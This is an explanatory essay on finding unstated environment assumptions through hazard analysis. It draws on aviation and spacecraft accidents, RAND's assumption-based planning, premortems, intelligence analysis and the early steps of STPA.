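# Finding unstated environment assumptions through hazard analysis

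## What an unstated environment assumption is and how one fails

An environment assumption is a statement about the world outside a system that must be true for a safety argument or mathematical proof about the system to apply. Every system has some. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of air traffic software, which cannot prevent a collision if a pilot is determined to hit another aircraft. Its designers have to assume that no pilot is determined to do so, because otherwise they would have to space aircraft so far apart that nobody could afford to fly.

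An assumption is unstated when a design or plan depends on it and no document records it. Many assumptions go unrecorded, either because everyone took them for granted or because nobody thought of them. Once someone writes an assumption down, others on the project can argue about it. Hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does, is one of the main tools for finding unstated assumptions.

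Unstated environment assumptions matter because even careful work can depend on them. If one is false, an accident can happen even though the software passed its tests, the proof is correct and every part works.

### The machine and the world

Research on software requirements explains how this is possible. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) separates the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine will act on and where people will judge its effects. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The boundary depends on what is being built. For the developers of an operating system kernel, the rest of the same computer is part of the environment.

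The machine and its environment share only certain events and states, such as the lift motor switching on or the state of a floor sensor. The customer's requirement is usually about something in the environment that the machine doesn't share. For example, the customer wants the lift car to arrive at the floor, but the machine can only switch the motor. Whether the car then arrives depends on facts about motors and shafts.

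Jackson gives numbers for those facts. If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it. When the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and stops. The machine can therefore start the motor, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and turn the motor off. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, so the car stops 0.25 inch below it. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches, the machine still follows the same rule exactly, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

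The general form needs three letters. R is the requirement, the condition in the world that the customer wants. S is the specification, the rule that the machine must follow, which mentions only the events and states that machine and world share. E is the set of assertions about the environment, which should be true whatever the machine does. The relation that has to hold among them is

E, S ⊢ R

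which reads: from E and S together, one can deduce R.

Jackson reads the sign in the middle strictly, so the deduction must go through with no further knowledge of the environment. This gives a working test for an unstated assumption. If a reader has to supply some fact about the world to get from the specification to the requirement, and that fact is not in E, it is an unstated assumption. But readers of arguments in ordinary prose supply such facts all the time without noticing.

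"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Jackson and Pamela Zave, gave the relation its best-known form. In Zave's summary, the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

E is harder to get right than it looks, partly because it describes the world as it will be once the machine is running. Machines change the world around them, so part of E is a forecast. Jackson mentions changes in traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict.

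E also mixes statements of very different strength. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* sorts them into three kinds, using an automatic car handbrake as the example. Some are consequences of natural law and will not fail. Some are hypotheses that happen to hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. Others are expectations about how people or other components will behave, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so somebody may have to, for instance with a written procedure. In the same example, a controller might release the handbrake when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. An analyst who looked only at brakes, engines and drivers would have had no reason to think about air conditioning.

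### The thrust reversers at Warsaw

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown by redirecting its engine thrust forwards. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so the software keeps them locked until the sensors indicate a landing.

Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, put the textbook version into the form above:

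- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors give pulses.
- E1: the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- E2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows validly from the three equivalences S, E1 and E2. But on a runway covered in water, the tyres can ride up on the film and slide without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. E2 is then false, because the aircraft is moving on the runway while its wheels are not turning. The sensors correctly give no pulses, the software correctly keeps the reversers locked, and R fails.

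Daniel Jackson tells the story this way too, and notes that he has simplified it. The real case is more complicated, but more useful for understanding assumptions. According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, wheel rotation played no part in unlocking the reversers. They unlocked when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. Wheel speed mattered for the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift. These would deploy either on the same signal or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

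The crew had heard warnings of windshear and came in about 20 knots fast, with a strong tailwind, banking slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, but the left gear did not register contact for another nine seconds. During that time the pilots pulled the reverser levers to full, and the reversers did not respond. By the time the left strut compressed, the aircraft had used up roughly 400 more metres and had 1,275 metres left. Water on the runway also made the wheel brakes less effective. The aircraft went off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the seventy people on board died.

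So the false premise was something like "an aircraft that has landed is resting its weight on both main legs". The software met its specification throughout, unlocking the reversers when the second strut compressed.

The premise failed even if the fault lay with the pilots, as the report largely concludes. The report names the crew's decisions as the cause: they accepted a tailwind well over the limit and did not break off a landing that had gone long. It lists the design of the braking logic only among the things that affected those decisions. But the premise was an expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, that pilots would put both landing gear legs down firmly and at nearly the same time. When that expectation failed, the crew had no way to override the lock. The designers' rule did keep the reversers from deploying in the air, but it did not ensure that they would be available on the ground.

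The same kind of premise failed again when a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012, as described in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA. The landing was so soft, and the crosswind so strong, that the weight switches did not trip. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The reversers were still stowed, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

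Daniel Jackson advises writing the critical property in terms of what matters, the aircraft being on the ground, instead of the sensor signal that stands in for it. Someone then has to defend the claim that the signal matches whether the aircraft is on the ground. That seems right, though it only helps if that person can think of the conditions, such as a crosswind, in which the claim is false.

### Valid proofs and unprotected users

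People who prove programs correct write this dependence as an assume-guarantee contract, A ⇒ G, which means that if assumption A holds, the system guarantees G.

A conditional of this sort is false only when A is true and G is false. If A is false, the conditional is true whether or not G holds, and logicians call it vacuously true. In the textbook version of Warsaw, let A be "E1 and E2" and G be the requirement R. On the flooded runway A is false, so the software satisfies its contract even though the aircraft is heading for the embankment. The user wanted G, but the proof established only "G, if A". Rechecking the proof will not help, because it contains no mistake.

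Engineers have an awkward incentive to add assumptions to A, because each one can make G easier to prove while reducing the situations the proof covers. If A contradicts itself or the specification, one can prove anything. Atlee and colleagues therefore ask engineers to check that the assumptions and the specification together entail the requirement, and that all of them can be true at once. Software tools can often do both checks, but no tool can compare A with an actual runway from the text alone. In the slides, an engineer may rescue a failed deduction by strengthening the assumptions, but must then show that they are valid, which requires work outside the logic.

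These problems are serious even when the assumption A is written down in full. They are worse when part of A is unstated, because the user then sees a guarantee with fewer conditions than it has.

Early evidence of how often such assumptions fail in practice comes from a study by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Distributed systems run on many computers at once and have to stay consistent when some of them crash or messages go missing, so they are hard to get right. The researchers examined three for which other groups had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to clients.

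None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols that the proofs were about, although the researchers looked there specifically. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system, the network and the disk, where the proof had assumed behaviour that the real environment did not provide. Three more were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. As expected, the proofs worked where they applied, and the bugs were in what the proofs took as given, though three research prototypes are too few to estimate a rate for verified software in general.

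### Three ways of failing

Nancy Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) divides the assumptions behind a safe design into three types, each of which fails in its own way.

The assumption may have been wrong from the start, without any change in the environment. The estimate made for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries before the aircraft entered service was wrong in this way. It was one failure of a certain kind in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

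A system may also not be built, run or maintained as its designers assumed. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a refrigeration unit was meant to keep a toxic chemical at a safe temperature. The plant switched the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which also removed the early warning. The 1984 gas release was one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An engineer who read only the design documents would not have known about either change.

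An assumption can also start out true and become false because of a later change. Sometimes the change happens inside the system, as when operators gradually adopt a workaround, and sometimes it comes from people who have no connection to the system and don't know its assumptions.

A good example of that last kind comes from coastal Washington State, where car ferries connect the islands and shores. Leveson and Thomas describe a local rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Such movement can mean that a thief is towing the car, but it also happens when a parked car is on a ferry. The device disabled the rental cars during ferry crossings, so nobody could drive them off on arrival. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

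Every device did what its makers intended. The ferry operator assumed that a car which drives onto the boat can drive off again, and probably nobody would have thought to write that down. Which of Leveson's three types the failure belongs to depends on whose system one is looking at. The ferry operator's assumption had been true for years and became false when a stranger bought a car with the anti-theft device. The device's designers assumed that only stolen cars move with their engines off, which was wrong from the start because the region had many ferries.

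More study before launch could have caught the device designers' mistake, but no amount of studying its own boats would have helped the ferry operator, which needed a way to notice what other people were changing. Telling engineers to list their assumptions is not much use in either case because, as Michael Jackson points out, there is no limit to the considerations that might turn out to bear on a statement about the physical world. Engineers need a procedure for deciding where to look.

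Three families of methods can help find unstated environment assumptions. In assumption-based planning, which the research organization RAND developed for the US Army, analysts start with a written plan and identify what would have to be true for it to work. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they start with the losses that people refuse to accept and work back through the commands and feedback that could lead to them. In an assurance case, they lay out the whole argument that a system is safe enough, including its evidence and assumptions, so that other people can challenge it.

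## Reading the assumptions out of a plan

The easiest place to look for unstated assumptions is an existing document, such as a plan or a specification. Assumption-based planning (ABP) starts with one. It began in 1987, when James Dewar and Morlie Levin of RAND were helping the US Army think about how it would fight 30 years later. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into the future, which even then looked doubtful over such a long period. The fall of the Berlin Wall two years later gave the Army reason to doubt its shorter forecasts too. Dewar set out the method at book length in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), and by then its users included foreign militaries, a water district and a Fortune 100 company.

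The later steps of ABP, from ranking the assumptions to preparing for their failure, all depend on having found them.

### What counts as an assumption

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, the RAND report that first described the general method, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but somebody inferred the number indirectly. The claim that Russia will be the main military threat to the United States sounds like a judgment to some people and an obvious fact to others. The method treats both as assumptions, so planners can list a statement without first settling whether it is true.

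A definition this broad also includes assumptions about gravity and the position of the continents, so ABP keeps only the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. The 1993 report calls these "important", and Dewar later used the clearer term "load-bearing". For example, the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to fight alongside allies, but its plans would not have changed much if it had fought alone in some conflict, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing because the whole concept depended on them.

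Dewar and colleagues sort assumptions into four kinds:

- **Directed:** someone higher up told the planners to assume it, for example that NATO would still exist in 15 years.
- **Elected:** the planners chose it themselves and wrote it down, for example that no major nuclear exchange would happen in the period.
- **Unrecognized:** nobody noticed it. The authors of a draft Army doctrine had not realized that they were counting on the United States to at least equal any enemy in long-range weapons.
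- **Suppressed:** people left it out of the document. The same draft depended on there still being a separate Army in 15 years.

Somebody has to think of an unrecognized assumption before it can be stated, whereas a suppressed assumption is already known and only needs somebody willing to state it. An Army officer, for example, would understandably not want to write a paragraph on whether the Army will exist. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether suppressed assumptions should stay out of print, but they advise planners to review them now and then, in private if necessary. Private review may be fine for an organization's own strategy, but it is harder to accept for a safety argument, because the people who rely on the argument usually don't take part in the review.

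### Working back from actions to beliefs

Ideally, a plan would be full of sentences of the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", but few plans are. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed applied ABP to Force XXI, the Army's mid-1990s concept for its operations in the early 21st century. They counted more than 470 uses of "will" and five of "therefore" in the main document. The analyst's job is to supply the missing links between assumptions about the world and planned actions.

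The Force XXI team first searched the plan electronically for "will", then looked at the sentences with "must", "can" and "may". They separated claims about the world from statements of what the Army would do.

Statements about actions are most useful when they express a choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals very little, because no army sets out to produce bad soldiers, whatever the world is like. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because an army could sensibly stress defence instead. For each choice, the analyst asks what the world must be like for it to be the right one. An army that prefers to attack is presumably assuming something, perhaps that it will find the enemy before the enemy finds it, and the analyst adds that assumption to the list.

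The team then put the plan back together by linking each action to the stated belief that explained it, which they called "rationalizing" the plan. Dewar's book teaches this as a standard technique. Planners rarely include an action for no reason, so an action that can't be linked to a stated belief probably has an unstated one behind it. The Force XXI document called for better measures to stop soldiers firing on their own side, but didn't explain why this needed more attention than before. The RAND team suggested that friend and foe would be harder to tell apart on an emptier battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer such deaths. They added that the Force XXI concept might itself be making the problem worse.

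A plan can also contain beliefs that no action addresses. The same document predicted that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need a lot of people, but the team found no planned action in response. They pointed out that if the Army decided to do nothing, it would be assuming that it already had enough people.

Analysts need evidence that a plan rests on an unstated assumption, because the planners may well deny having made it. To show that the draft doctrine assumed effective long-range weapons, Dewar and colleagues would note where the doctrine relied on those weapons, how it would suffer without them, and that the documents never discussed what to do in that case. Speeches, testimony, earlier studies, remarks in meetings, and interviews can add to the evidence. For Force XXI, the main author and the office that maintained the concept confirmed every unstated assumption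 that the RAND team had drawn from the documents.

The authors' agreement matters less in a safety argument than in ABP. If a design fails whenever some condition is false, it depends on that condition, even if its authors say they never considered it.

Once the team can't improve the list further, they should show it to someone else. Dewar recommends presenting it with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." This wording makes it easier for a newcomer to add something that seems too obvious to mention. He reports that planners find some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

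Other RAND researchers developed a version for groups. Arena and Mayer (2014), in *Identifying Acquisition Framing Assumptions Through Structured Deliberation*, describe a workshop for finding the three to five central assumptions behind a weapons program. Participants from different backgrounds write down their ideas alone before discussing them, because listening to others and waiting for a turn leaves less attention for thinking. A neutral facilitator should run the meeting, not the program manager. One of the failed assumptions that prompted this work was that strong commercial demand for launches would save the government money on a new family of American rockets. Its failure contributed to a formal breach of the program's cost limits.

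These methods work best when the text contains some trace of the assumption. When it doesn't, the book apparently offers a thought experiment. According to an online summary, Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), planners imagine sleeping for 20 years and waking up with ten yes-or-no questions to find out whether their organization has survived. The questions they choose point to what they are counting on today.

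### What the searches found

The Army 21 team read the draft doctrine and its supporting documents, interviewed the developers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. The 1993 report lists nine of the 23 as a sample and describes only the implicit ones among them as arguably important.

That result is striking, but the sample is small and the judges were the people who had found the implicit assumptions. The results for Force XXI are more mixed. The RAND team listed about 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones, and a senior general sent the list to 36 Army planning units for comment. Thirty replied, suggesting about three dozen more implicit assumptions, although nobody had yet confirmed that the concept depended on those. The replies identified thirteen assumptions as both important and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make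 them false. Most of the thirteen were already in the Army's own documents.

A written assumption can be just as dangerous as an unwritten one. One explicit assumption was that Asia would need the most attention of any region. Many of the Army's planners rejected it, and the document's writers then explained that one person had suggested it in a comment on a draft. The reviewers also disputed the implicit assumptions that the Army could always force an enemy to fight and that every operation would have clear objectives achievable by ordinary military means. They thought both were untrue in many operations.

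Dewar's best-known business example is a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. When the RAND team mentioned this to the head of planning, he seemed taken aback, then agreed that it would be prudent to consider a couple of downturns. The market fell before the company had finished considering them. Dewar says the fall did not take the company entirely by surprise, though it was not fully prepared.

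### One sentence about invoices

The same search works on a single sentence of a specification. Suppose a company wants a software agent to pay its bills, and specifies that "the agent pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order". A purchase order lists what a buyer wants from a supplier and at what price.

The sentence expresses a choice. The company could have had the agent ask whoever requested the goods, or look at the warehouse's records, and it chose to trust the purchase order. Presumably the company wants to pay only what it owes. To get from the rule to that result, a reader has to supply at least these assumptions:

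1. Employees who can create purchase orders are honest. An employee who registers a cousin as a supplier can write the order, have the cousin send the invoice, and the two will match perfectly.
2. Suppliers deliver what they bill for. The order shows what the company asked for, which may not be what arrived.
3. The invoice comes from the supplier, and so does the bank account number on it. A stranger who has seen an order could send a matching invoice with a different account.
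4. Nobody collects twice on the same order.
5. Employees write the order before they buy. If a plumber has already fixed an urgent leak and the agent won't pay him, the easiest thing for a busy manager to do is write an order that copies his invoice.
6. Suppliers don't exploit the definition of a match. If the agent ignores differences of up to 2 percent, a supplier who finds out can add 1.9 percent to every bill.
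7. Somebody cancels or corrects an order when the company changes its mind.

The words "only if" also leave a gap, because they forbid the agent to pay an invoice that doesn't match but don't require it to pay one that does. An agent that never paid anyone would satisfy the specification, but suppliers would eventually stop delivering. Bills for rent, tax and electricity may have no purchase order.

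The rule creates some of these assumptions. Before the company introduced it, managers had little reason to write orders after the fact, and suppliers had no 2 percent margin to discover. Dewar describes the same effect in business planning, where a manufacturer responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. The manufacturer then needs the new equipment to arrive on time and interest rates to stay stable for three years, neither of which was part of its original problem.

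Fixes also add assumptions. Before paying a supplier, many companies require a record that the goods arrived, as part of a check accountants call a three-way match. This helps against suppliers who bill for goods they never sent, but only if the person who signs for a delivery has counted it.

Deriving the list took some knowledge of how people cheat on invoices. In ABP, the analyst asks what the world must be like for the plan to work, but an analyst who has never heard of payment fraud might list only two or three assumptions.

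### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. In Klein's procedure (*Performing a Project Premortem*, 2007), the leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have shared them all. Afterward, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

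Each reason for failure given in a premortem contradicts an assumption in the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software project said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The team had assumed that they would. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. This suggests that premortems are particularly good at finding assumptions that people know about but don't mention, which a search of the text is unlikely to find.

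The experimental evidence is thin, and people have sometimes overstated it. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found only that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were any good. Klein, however, cites the experiment as showing that imagining this makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons.

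Several later experiments measured confidence in a plan. Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown under five conditions. The students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (*Premortem*, 2020) gave 53 students a university's plan to handle a possible security breach by making everyone change their email password within five days. Confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024; d = 0.81, a large effect). In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems had about the same effect on confidence, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

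Less confidence in an untested plan is probably healthy, but people can lose confidence without finding anything wrong with the plan.

In the most relevant experiment, Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original project had missed. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility.

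The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and they were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed. This is good evidence, although it comes from only about 20 teams (101 people), all working on one scenario. The result matters because a project team accepts every risk it fails to identify and leaves it unmanaged, as Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, points out.

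Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of energy contractors, recommended premortems as a best practice after reviewing 39 of them from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts for the Pentagon, reports that the team learned something new from every premortem. Both judgments come from people who already use the technique, and learning something new is only weak evidence that it works well.

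Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, the results of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress, and participants may use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Their caution is understandable, but assumptions that a group finds and doesn't write down remain unstated, and the next team will have to find them again.

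### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a similar technique, the key assumptions check, for judgments such as whether a foreign government will survive the year. They list the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. In a typical version, described in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, a group that includes outsiders sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. The group is looking for what would have to be true for a conclusion to follow from the evidence, rather than for an action to make sense, as in ABP. A safety case contains both actions and conclusions, so either technique can be useful.

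American intelligence agencies widely adopted such structured techniques after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but did little to find out whether the techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study (Artner, Girven and Bruce), found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results. One form of structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. Another technique reduced confirmation bias, but only in people who were not intelligence professionals. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check.

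The RAND researchers then did their own pilot study of 63 intelligence papers: 29 long assessments from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council and 20 from a mixed CIA and military sample. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique. One of the CIA papers relied largely on a check of four key assumptions. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence for and against it, asked what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was.

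The researchers thought this paper was effective, and that papers using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. But these were their own judgments of a small sample, and they did not examine whether any of the papers were accurate. Better analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques.

They observed that many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed their key assumptions at the beginning but offered no alternative in case an assumption was false. This should worry anyone who reviews safety documents, because a section headed "Assumptions" does not show that anybody questioned the assumptions in it.

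### The evidence for ABP

The evidence for ABP is weaker than that for premortems. It consists mostly of case reports by the people who developed the method, and many of the applications were proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine them. In a 2001 critique of a military concept called Rapid Decisive Operations, Echevarria identified several faulty assumptions, including that every kind of national power could contribute to a fast operation, when blockades and sanctions usually take a long time to work. He recommended adapting ABP for developing such concepts, which shows some independent interest, but this was not a test of the method.

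Dewar is fairly open about this. He writes that a typical application finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented. The 1993 report goes further and argues that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even watching one plan for years would not prove it unless the organization ran a competing plan in parallel. The report proposes asking instead whether planners find the method useful, and by that standard it calls ABP a success. That standard is generous, because planners can find a method useful even when it misses the assumption that later ruins their plan.

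They are right that it takes years to learn whether plans turn out better. But the narrower question of whether analysts find more assumptions can be tested in an afternoon, as in the torpedo experiment, by giving teams an old plan with a known flaw and seeing who finds it. Dewar's account of how ABP has fared mentions no such trial.

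## Working back from losses to the ways they could happen

Assumption-based planning needs a document to search. STPA can begin before there is a design, because it starts from losses instead. Leveson and Thomas teach the method in four steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the losses and hazards | What people with a stake in the system value | Losses, hazards, a system boundary, and constraints that the system must satisfy |
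| 2. Draw the control structure | The constraints, and whatever engineers know about the design | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback |
| 3. Find the unsafe control actions | The hazards, and every command in the diagram | Commands that are hazardous in a stated context, and a rule against each |
| 4. Build causal scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the diagram | Accounts of how each hazard could come about |

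Analysts often have to go back a step. For example, if they find a dangerous command that doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the list is probably missing one.

### Accidents in which every part works

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its landing in December 1999. It used descent engines to slow its fall and had to turn them off as soon as it touched the ground, because running them longer could damage it. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was supposed to detect touchdown, but the legs unfolding on the way down could also trip the sensors for a moment. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software probably started using the sensor data 40 metres above the surface, acted on the false signal and shut the engines down. The lander would then have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, about 50 miles per hour.

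Nobody can be sure of this because the lander sent no data during its descent, as the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) notes. The board found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling, but according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, it could not rule out other causes, such as a micrometeoroid damaging the heat shield.

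The lander's software and everything else on it worked as specified. Thomas (2024) goes through the sequence in *STPA Introduction*: the legs unfolded as planned, the vibration was within the design limits, the signal went to the computer as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* nevertheless blamed a software flaw.

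Most older methods of hazard analysis look for things that fail. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. In an early example from the laboratory, a hot-water tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to lift and its gas shutoff also fails. In FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), engineers work in the other direction, asking how each component could fail and tracing the effects. In HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), they consider deviations from what the designers intended, such as too much flow in a pipe. HAZOP covers more than broken parts, but it can miss cases where the intended behaviour is itself dangerous.

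According to Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, the lander's safety assessment used failure-based methods and missed the problem. The legs unfold at the same time, so three working touchdown sensors could all give a false signal. Thomas shows how easily an assessor could miss this. The assessor might calculate that all three sensors would have to fail together to cause a false touchdown reading, and that the odds of this are one in a billion.

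STPA uses a different model of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part is one possible reason. The model's basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which can be a person or a computer, gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. From the feedback, the controller forms a belief about the state of the process, called its process model, and uses it to choose the next command. Thomas lists four things that any controller needs, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of it. The lander's software had a goal and could affect the engines, but its model was wrong because it had no reliable way to find out whether the lander was on the ground.

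People can form false beliefs in the same way. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, workers reported that a pressure test had succeeded when oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed their procedure, but earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key reading meaningless. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses the case to show that analysts miss such errors when they treat human error as a departure from the rules.

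An engineer could write "false touchdown signal" into a fault tree, but Thomas objects that the technique gives no procedure for finding such entries, so the tree records only what the analysts happened to think of. He cites a real fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that omitted the case where an alert appears and the air traffic controller doesn't notice it. The criticism is fair, though Thomas is a developer of the rival method, STPA, and its last step also depends on what people happen to think of.

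### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. To identify losses, analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and turn each answer into its opposite. For example, if a stakeholder values a scientific mission, analysts would list "loss of the mission" as a loss.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. To identify hazards, analysts therefore need to draw a boundary between the system and its environment, and Leveson and Thomas advise putting the parts that designers have some control over inside the system. At a nuclear power plant, engineers can control whether radioactive material escapes, but they can't control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest town is. So the release is a hazard, and the wind is part of the environment.

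Because the definition specifies a worst-case environment, analysts don't have to predict the weather. They only have to agree that some wind could carry the material to people. The release then goes on the list, and the engineers work on preventing it. If the definition specified the likely environment instead, the analysts might find that the wind usually blows out to sea and give the release a low priority. Their analysis would then depend on the wind continuing to blow that way and on nobody building houses on the far shore.

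Using this definition, the makers of the anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on the Washington ferries could have listed "the device disables a car that nobody is stealing" as a hazard without thinking of a ferry. It is a hazard if there is any place where a disabled car causes serious trouble.

The drawback is that the analysis removes very little from the list. People can rank hazards by how bad the losses are, but STPA does not estimate how likely the hazards are. In the handbook, Leveson defends this by saying that people are bad at judging the likelihood of unusual events, and that real projects have dismissed hazards as marginal when there were plausible ways for them to happen. A team with a small budget will still have to decide what to fix first, and will probably consider likelihood when it does.

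The most common mistake at this step is to list a cause as a hazard. Brake failure, for example, is one cause of the hazard that an aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing, which can also happen with working brakes. Another mistake is to list a state that the system needs to be in, such as an aircraft being in flight. An aircraft in flight could crash, but an airline can't operate without flying. The handbook also warns against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

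For the Mars Polar Lander, the loss is a failed mission, and one hazard is that the lander is falling too fast to survive touchdown. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the lander must slow to a survivable speed before it reaches the ground. The natural boundary goes around the whole lander, with Mars outside, but a team writing only the software would draw a smaller one. For that team, the legs and sensors are part of the environment, in Michael Jackson's sense, so a belief about when the sensors trip is an environment assumption.

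The assumptions this step exposes are usually about whose losses count and who will deal with the other losses. According to the handbook, analysts should write down any losses they exclude, so that someone who would suffer one of them can object.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, placing those with more authority higher up. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback. A simple diagram of aviation has air traffic control at the top, followed by the flight crew, the aircraft's automation, and then the engines, brakes and other physical parts. The diagram can also include managers and regulators.

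If the design is unfinished, analysts can work out which arrows to draw from each controller's responsibilities. For example, a computer responsible for braking automatically after landing needs feedback on whether the aircraft has landed, perhaps from switches that detect weight on the wheels. If it must also release and reapply the brakes during a skid, it needs the wheels' speed to detect the skid.

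This exercise tends to expose the assumption that a controller can get the information its job requires. Some diagrams show a controller that has to decide without the necessary feedback, or feedback going to someone who can't act on it. Others show two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine, with no way to detect the conflict. In that case, the designers may have assumed that the controllers would always agree, or that each would know what the other was doing.

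A common mistake is to use vague labels, such as "command" instead of "open valve", which leaves nothing specific to test in the next step. Another is to assume that what an arrow shows will happen. An arrow from air traffic control to the crew means only that controllers have a way to send instructions. They may still send the wrong ones, the radio may fail, or the pilots may not obey.

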